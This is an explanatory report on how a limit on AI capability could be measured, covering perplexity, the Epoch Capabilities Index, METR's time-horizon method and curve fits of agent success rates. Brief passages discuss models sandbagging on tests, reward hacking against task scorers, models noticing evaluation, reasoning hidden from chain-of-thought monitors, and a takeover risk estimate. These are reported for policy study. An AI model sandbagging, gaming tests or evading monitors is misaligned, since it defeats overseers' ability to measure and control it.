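# Task Time Horizon and Autonomy Levels as Measures for a Limit on AI Capability

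## Why a limit on AI capability needs a measure

A capability ceiling is a rule against building or using AI systems above a stated level of ability. Most of its advocates want it to be temporary. They would hold AI at or near human ability, or let it pass that level in agreed steps, while researchers work out how to keep more capable systems safe. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. In August, the letter prompted *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. By December, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing in public about which number a limit should use.

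The argument for a limit on AI capability is that safety research needs time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, argues that it needs enough time at each stage of AI development before the next begins, even if AI systems come to do most of the research. Some opponents of restraint accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing AI development. Carlsmith replies that their position amounts to a plan to die in those scenarios.

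He is less confident about restraint in practice. An international regime could concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give authoritarian states an advantage. It could also build up an "overhang" of unused progress, which developers would apply all at once if the limit ended. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that almost every way of slowing AI has this drawback, and that rivals can steal methods that a company has discovered but not used. They still favour delay, unless the later acceleration does more harm than the extra time does good. These objections apply whichever measure the limit uses.

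A toy race between two countries, also from Carlsmith, illustrates why the unit matters. Suppose a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing looks better if the rival is also rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and even a purely selfish country may do better to hold back. Each country therefore needs a way to find out what the other is doing, and an inspector cannot check a promise to stay "near human level".

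### Why "human level" is not yet a rule

Human level is a troublesome limit because capability can be jagged, meaning far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. A pocket calculator is an extreme case, and current AI systems are jagged across a much broader range of tasks. OpenAI's recent models have reached expert level in cybersecurity and produced results on open problems in mathematics, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Yet the same generation of systems does far less well on the untidy work of a research company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the task length a model should be able to complete, based on benchmark scores, with internal figures from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the expected length was 33 times what OpenAI found on its own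 work and 41 times what Google found.

So the same system is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and a rule has to specify which tasks count. A limit that applied as soon as a machine beat people at any one task would have banned calculators, while waiting until AI matched people at every task would let it get far beyond them at most tasks first.

The rule also has to specify which people AI is compared with. The AI Futures Project uses two milestones that could each count as "human level" in a statute. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. The other is AI that beats the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a worked example with illustrative figures, the group puts the gap between them at a year and a half of full-speed development, and the chance of irreversible AI takeover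 at 75% if that development runs unchecked. A law that didn't specify which milestone it meant would leave most of its limit undefined.

### The proposals and their yardsticks

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman published the most direct proposal on November 30, 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not name a first limit, say who would check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They favour perplexity as the measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

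The case for that yardstick had come eight days earlier from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it),

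and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better. Developers usually take the figure after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. They then call the logarithm "pretraining loss".

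Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores. According to Stanciuc, GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99, and the company's latest systems score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but admits that he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

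That window may be close. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the scores for METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. Their paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, reports that log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a log-perplexity of 0.732. If the new rate held, OpenAI would reach 0.70 two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months.

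Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He shares the aim, which he describes as avoiding recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight, but he doubts that a limit can rest on pretraining loss alone. He would keep loss as an early warning and also track a broad score of the finished model's ability, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, how far AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research still involves a person. The fullest press account of his argument is in Chinese, in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

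The broad score he has in mind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single number. The AI Futures Project had already suggested using it in August. One of the group's options would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to serving outside customers (70%, for example) and another to openly published safety research (25%). Regulators would tighten or relax these requirements based on the ECI or a similar measure. Another option would let companies build stronger models, but they could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier or scored below a set ECI. In the long run, the group would prefer a maximum level of risk, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk.

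Nobody in this exchange has said at what level of ability AI should stop advancing. The AI Futures Project gives the firmest numbers, but they are for shares of computing power, the age of a model and a monthly risk.

### Five tests for a measure

Kaplan's objections and the weaknesses Pachocki conceded in his essay suggest five tests for any measure. It should rise with the danger, make sense to lawmakers, be available before release, be hard to game, and keep working as systems improve.

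**Rising with the danger.** Perplexity has trouble here because it describes a model after pretraining only. Developers then put the model through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever succeeded. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
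| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the stronger model. Three successive Claude Sonnet models from Anthropic likewise had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Pachocki had named advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this weakness for models that anyone can download. Among those trained to reason at length, the ECI at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as ECI did at the open frontier as a whole. If the most advanced private models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and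 colleagues, 2026) also proves that perplexity can be an unsuitable guide to which of two models is better.

Danger also does not always rise with ability. Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He offers some evidence that larger base models behave better. In automated audits of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan concedes that this evidence is weak, because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. He also grants that lower loss has a drawback, since models can then do more without writing their reasoning down, which makes them harder to monitor. The two companies disagree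 about which effect is larger, and the published data are not enough to settle the question.

The measure should make sense to lawmakers, because a legislator who votes for a limit should know roughly what it permits. According to Larsen and colleagues' summary, Pachocki listed "detachment from actionable evaluations" among his caveats, and this is a serious concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes his comment but is otherwise fairly friendly to the metric.

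Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, and this alone lowers their perplexity per token, as Davidmanheim notes. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, yet the two score nearly the same on Anthropic's capability index, at 179.4 and 176.4. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared test set. That seems right, but even with comparable numbers, a legislator would not know what a system with a loss of 0.70 can do.

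The ECI has the same weakness in a milder form. A system that scores 150 ranks above one that scores 140, but the scores don't measure what either can do. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is about as wide as the gap between Fable 5.2 and the strongest model Anthropic was using internally in November.

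**Being available before release.** Perplexity does best on this criterion. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and so before the model can act on anything. The ECI requires a finished model. Even a score on the day of release may come too late, since a company can use a model in its own research long before releasing it. Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the last scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index. A useful measure must cover such models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could test them. Kaplan also supports a pause of some days between the end of training and a model's first use in AI research, to allow time for the tests.

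The measure should be hard to game. Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but under a ceiling they would want their systems to look weak, which takes different safeguards. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that can never produce the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan lists subtler methods, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding secondary training goals, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to weaken the final product, and customers do not pay for a good pretraining loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by making it worse.

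Faking a low ECI is harder. The company must either sell a worse product or have its model underperform on purpose during tests, which is called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch sandbagging in most cases by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. It also proposes having automated auditors review the company's research for signs of training to sandbag. Both checks require deep access to the company, so how well the metric resists gaming depends partly on the inspectors.

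One way a measure can stop working is by running out of range. Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so legitimate scores cannot go much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting them. Perplexity does not have an exam's fixed ceiling, but Pachocki also cautions that its floor is unknown. Nobody knows how predictable text can become, or how much ability remains to be gained near that floor.

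Other measures keep their range but stop tracking ability. The computing power used in training is the clearest example, because legislators have already written it into law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define the most advanced models by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Yet according to Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish, quoted by 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that were the most capable available. Better algorithms had made the threshold obsolete within a few years. Kaplan thinks a company could now stay at the frontier without crossing it in a single training run. METR's latest survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure, which suggests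 that direct tests of ability are running into problems too.

### Two candidates

The time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI system is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR estimates it from a system's successes and failures on tasks that skilled people have also been timed on. Its great attraction is that lawmakers can understand the unit. A lawmaker who has no feel for a log-perplexity of 0.7 can picture a job that takes a competent engineer a day, and can ask what might go wrong if software did that job unsupervised. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers METR's coding trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate programming, though it concedes that the trend has flaws.

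In February 2026 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared the plot of time horizons to the curve of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide record gave scientists and governments one rising line to argue over, in a unit they all accepted, and a measure that did the same for AI would be very valuable. But the concentration of carbon dioxide exists independently of measurement, so two good instruments will agree on it, while a time horizon depends on which tasks the testers chose and which people they timed. The gap that Naam found between benchmark estimates and company work suggests how much those choices can matter.

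Autonomy levels instead grade how much a system does without a person deciding or approving, from a tool that acts only on instruction to a system that runs by itself. They are appealing because they bear directly on the danger Kaplan describes, AI research that proceeds without human oversight. Ben Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of model development done by AI, and people's ability to monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores. Laws already limit what trainee doctors and pilots may do without supervision, so a limit on AI autonomy would take a familiar form. If such a limit worked, a system could become more skilled while people kept making the decisions.

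The word "autonomy" has two meanings, and a law would have to distinguish them. Granted autonomy is how much independence a system's operators allow it. Autonomous capability is the system's ability to complete long tasks by itself when allowed to. An operator can change granted autonomy in an afternoon by rewriting the system's permissions, but doing so doesn't change the model's autonomous capability.

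## How a time horizon is measured

The time horizon is an attempt to quantify autonomous capability. METR introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which applied it to models going back to 2019. The researchers wanted a scale that would outlast any one benchmark and could compare models as weak as GPT-2 with models as strong as Claude 3.7. Human working time can measure a three-second question and a week-long project on the same scale.

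Kwa and colleagues credit the idea to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who proposed in 2023 that human time could put AI capabilities in context. They note similar ideas in work by Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) also cite a precedent from educational testing, the Lexile Framework, which ties reading scores to an outside scale that people can interpret.

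METR uses the time a task takes humans to predict how hard it is for AI. The link between the two isn't obvious, and METR's reasons for relying on it are mostly empirical. According to METR's first announcement of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. In the data from Kwa and colleagues, the logarithm of human time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in models' success rates. Models also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. These tasks therefore seem to share a common difficulty, which human time tracks fairly well, at least for software.

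### Choosing the tasks

The original task suite had 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 are varied software tasks from HCAST, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are hard problems in machine-learning research engineering from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. The other 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote them because it needed tasks short enough to measure models from before 2023.

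In one of the shortest tasks, which takes people about three seconds, they pick out the shell script from four files, one of which is called "run.sh". In a 56-minute task, a programmer gets example files in two data formats and has to infer the conversion rules before writing a Python program that converts one format to the other. In an eight-hour task, the programmer has to write custom code for graphics processors to speed up a tool that tests trading decisions on past data, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up while keeping every existing function. Kwa and colleagues judge that tasks need to be about an hour long before they could stand alone as paid projects.

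Every task must be self-contained, and a program must be able to score the result. Automatic scoring lets METR run each model hundreds of times and score people and models by the same standard. It also excludes much ordinary work, such as tasks that depend on persuading a colleague or whose quality only an expert can judge.

### Timing the people

METR pays people, called baseliners, to attempt tasks so that it can record how long the tasks take. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. Their attempts at the original suite numbered more than 800 and took 2,529 hours in total.

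A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 16 hours, their ordinary average is 6 hours 20 minutes, mostly because of the slowest person, while the geometric mean is about 3 hours 10 minutes. The geometric mean also suits the later calculation, which uses the logarithm of human time, because its logarithm is the average of the individual times' logarithms.

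This calculation ignores people's failed attempts, although only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. If two people finish a task in five hours and two others never finish it, the recorded time is five hours, the same as for a task that all four finish in five hours, even though the first task is surely harder. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed attempts, and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Ignoring these failures therefore probably makes AI systems look weaker than they are.

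Some tasks have no usable measured human time. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks in the original suite. In the larger suite that METR adopted in 2026, 29% of tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and the others typically have about four human attempts each.

### Running the AI system

METR tests a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it act in repeated steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, describes how this is done. The testers first use a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. This effort to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. They then test the model on a separate, larger set, so that they don't tune the scaffold to the tasks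 used for the measurement.

In the 2025 study, the testers ran each model about eight times on each task. METR now uses six runs. Each run has a limit on the time and tokens the model may use. A full evaluation takes about a thousand runs, which could in theory be done in a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because tasks break, equipment fails and people have to check the results.

METR then counts each run as a success or a failure. Many tasks are already pass-or-fail. When a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. For HCAST tasks, this is the target the baseliners were trying to reach, and for RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A run that falls just short of the threshold counts as a failure, like a run that achieves nothing.

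The reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people check them and settle the final scores. Even when a program scores the test, the result therefore depends partly on human judgement, and a regulator who relied on time horizons would also be relying on that judgement.

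### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for every task and a record of how often the model succeeded at it. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards near-certain failure on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the predicted probability of success on a task with human time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so p is one half whatever the value of b.

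Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as p = σ(b × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With natural logarithms, e^(−b(log h − log t)) equals (t/h)^b, which gives the formula above. The odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) are (h/t)^b, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by 2^(−b).

Take a model with a horizon of 120 minutes and b = 0.8. For a 30-minute task, t/h is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power 0.8 is about 0.33, so the predicted success rate is 1/1.33, or 75%. For an eight-hour task, t/h is 4, and 4 to the power 0.8 is about 3.03, so the rate is 1/4.03, or 25%. A second, imaginary model with the same horizon but a steeper curve shows how much b matters:

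| Human time for the task | Success if b = 0.8 | Success if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 75% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 64% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 6% |

Both models would have a published horizon of two hours. The one with the flatter curve fails a quarter of half-hour tasks but completes a quarter of eight-hour tasks, about four times as many as the other. The horizon alone doesn't show this difference, which matters a good deal to anyone worried about what an AI system might manage on a lucky attempt.

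The fitting program finds the values of h and b that best match the recorded successes and failures. Tasks often come in families of close variants, and a large family could dominate the result. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so nine variants of one problem count as much as three unrelated tasks. The procedure resembles item response theory, the statistical method used for many school and psychological tests, which estimates each question's difficulty from test-takers' answers. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance, using the time humans take to complete it, so the result is expressed in units of time.

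A 50% prediction at a given length is an average across tasks. The model may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others, because the time a task takes people leaves out much of what makes it easy or hard for a model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

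The formula also assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the systems, which predicted held-out data better. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

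This is a flaw in how the measure describes older models, but it matters less for a capability ceiling. Any ceiling proposed now would be in hours or more, and above half an hour the relation is close to the straight line that METR assumed. However, the suite has so few long tasks that the relation is hard to check in that range.

Nguyen and Fithian also define the horizon more exactly. For each length t, the system has an average probability of solving tasks of that length drawn from a distribution *D*. The horizon is the t at which this average equals one half, so it is undefined unless *D* is specified. METR's figures are for software tasks that a program can score.

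### Three common misreadings

A five-hour horizon means that an AI system has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person five hours. People often misread it as the time the system can work unattended. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully, because they write code faster, look up less and often get a program right on the first try where a person would revise it. METR doesn't publish exact running times, which vary with the company hosting the model and the details of the set-up. A rule that switched every system off after an hour would therefore be very different from a one-hour limit on the horizon, and might allow a system to do most of a day's human work.

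METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. It treats a search through ten million words for a few hidden facts the same way, since many people could each search a portion. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

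That distinction is clear for an hour's work but much less clear for a month's. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that several people could hardly share the debugging of one failing test, whereas a month-long software project divides fairly well and may even benefit from a written plan for dividing it. She suspects that most projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, a system that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it.

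Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this would fully succeed, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. Still, by March 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler that were imperfect but good enough to surprise people. Either would take one person weeks or months. These projects were unusually well specified, but they suggest that agents with a horizon of hours can do much larger projects. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would give less credit for work that people can do in parallel.

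An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI system can do what an employee does in a working day. METR's baseliners come to each task with little or no prior context, like a new recruit or a freelancer, while someone who has worked on a project for years knows where things are and what went wrong last time. Kwa and colleagues found that on a small set of real repairs and changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At those ratios, a contractor's eight-hour task would take a maintainer between about 27 minutes and an hour and a half.

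The AI agents did about as well on these jobs as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The low-context worker therefore seems to be the right comparison for AI systems that also start without context. METR acknowledges that its human times probably overstate how long a professional would need for equivalent work in a normal job. This makes AI systems look stronger compared with an experienced employee, a bias opposite in direction to the one from failed attempts.

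### How the test has changed

METR has revised the suite as AI systems have improved. Version 1.1, from January 2026, kept the definition and the basic procedure but changed many of the tasks and the software that runs them:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | January 2026 |
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
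| Software for running the tests | Vivaria | Inspect |

METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15. It also revised the description, the human time or both for another 53. Most of the tasks it dropped or rewrote had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. Human timing is the weak point. METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, to 31, but people had timed only five of them, and the other 26 rested on estimates. A professional needs a full working day or more for one proper attempt at such a task, and a good average requires several people to succeed.

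Changing the software affected the estimates less than changing the tasks did. METR built Vivaria, while Inspect is an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute that many testers use. When METR compared the two on the original tasks with five models, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them. On the new suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with one system and 119 with the other. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, although the models had not changed. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

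METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also finds that reasonable changes to the statistical analysis generally left the estimates within their existing wide margins of error, while the choice of tasks had a very large effect. Only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. If the tasks near a particular length are unusually tidy or come from one subject, they can shift the horizon of any model whose ability lies near that length.

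Version 1.1 soon had too few difficult tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated, and by May METR was warning that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. METR needed longer tasks, but those were the hardest for people to time.

Kinniment and colleagues published version 2 in November 2026. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original, and more of its tasks are open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same update, METR tested models' judgement in AI research. In one exercise, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored for usefulness, and in another, the models graded philosophical arguments.

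Exercises like these are closer to the work that matters most for automating AI research, but they are less simple than the original method. No program can decide whether a proposed evaluation is useful, so the result depends on the standards of the researchers who read it. An outside inspector could rerun METR's data-conversion task and expect the same score for the same program, but could reproduce a result from the evaluation-design exercise only with judges who agreed with METR's.

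## What success rate counts as reliable

A law against AI systems that can "reliably" do a day's human work would need to specify what success rate counts as reliable. METR's headline time horizons use a success rate of 50%, and its charts also give a horizon at 80%. Nguyen and Fithian's definition works for any success rate, and raising the rate from 50% to 99% can shorten the same system's horizon from hours to seconds.

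### From 50% to 99%

METR's fitted curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), with h the 50% horizon and b the steepness. Solving it for the task length t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the horizon is h × 4^(−1/b). At 99%, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, so the horizon is h × 99^(−1/b).

METR originally estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. The first figure is 5.48 times the second, so 4^(1/b) is 5.48 and b is about 0.8. On that curve, the 99% horizon is roughly 1/280 of the 50% horizon, or half a minute. A one-hour limit on the 50% horizon would have banned GPT-5, while a one-hour limit on the 80% horizon would have allowed it.

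The half-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are harder to design and it is harder to measure how long people take on them. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that each range of task lengths would need about 300 highly varied tasks, more than all of version 1.1 contained. With fewer, the test could miss the kind of task that a system fails at in real use. Faulty tasks would also have to make up far less than 1% of the total. If scoring errors made 2% of tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

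The 80% horizon is better supported, but it isn't a separate measurement. The same note calls it "kind of an afterthought". The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model's results on very long tasks can change its estimated 80% horizon. In a study of modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The best-fitting curve was much steeper without the occasional failures on easy tasks.

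Fitting other reasonable curves raises recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure and corrected it in March 2026. A penalty term had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which generally lowered the 80% horizons. GPT-5's original figures predate the correction. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refits the earlier release of METR's data and gets a slope of 1.11 for GPT-5. If the 50% horizon stays at 137 minutes, that slope implies an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of just over two minutes. The 99% figure is four times the earlier extrapolation.

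### A half-life for AI agents

A simpler model needs only one adjustable number. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task requires. Success then declines as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon at success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is the half-life, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. For GPT-5, these horizons are about 44 minutes and 2 minutes.

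Ord's explanation is that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. This would explain why a system that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If the system has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The model also suggests that AI agents are poor at recovering from their own earlier mistakes.

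Horizons were doubling about every seven months in the data Ord used. At that pace, under the half-life model, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. The 50% and 80% horizons had almost identical doubling times, 212 and 213 days, as the model predicts if the underlying failure rate falls steadily from one generation of systems to the next.

Ord found that his curve fitted the six agents he examined about as well as METR's, though he didn't test this formally. It fitted people's results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better than AI agents at noticing and repairing mistakes. Ord also suggested that the human data combine people of different abilities, with the stronger ones accounting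 for more of the successes as tasks get longer.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant rate by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time:

p(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early part is more likely to survive the next. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI system. The leading systems had values between about 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for people. More capable systems had lower failure rates overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

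These results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate and took 0.6 as a typical value for AI. The shape makes a large difference to tasks far from the horizon, even between a person and an AI system with the same 50% horizon:

| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical AI fit (k = 0.6) | Human fit (k = 0.37) |
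|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

On this reading, people do worse than AI on short tasks and much better on very long ones.

But when Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's on 14 language models, each curve was the better fit for seven. The curves predict nearly equal horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, but at very high rates their predictions differ by a factor of ten or more. In an example Ord gives, the Weibull's 99% horizon is one twentieth of METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull as an account of how agents fail, and concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

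For GPT-5, the three curves give these horizons if all of them pass through 137 minutes at 50%:

| Success rate | METR's curve | Half-life | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 10% | 34 hours | 8 hours | 17 hours |

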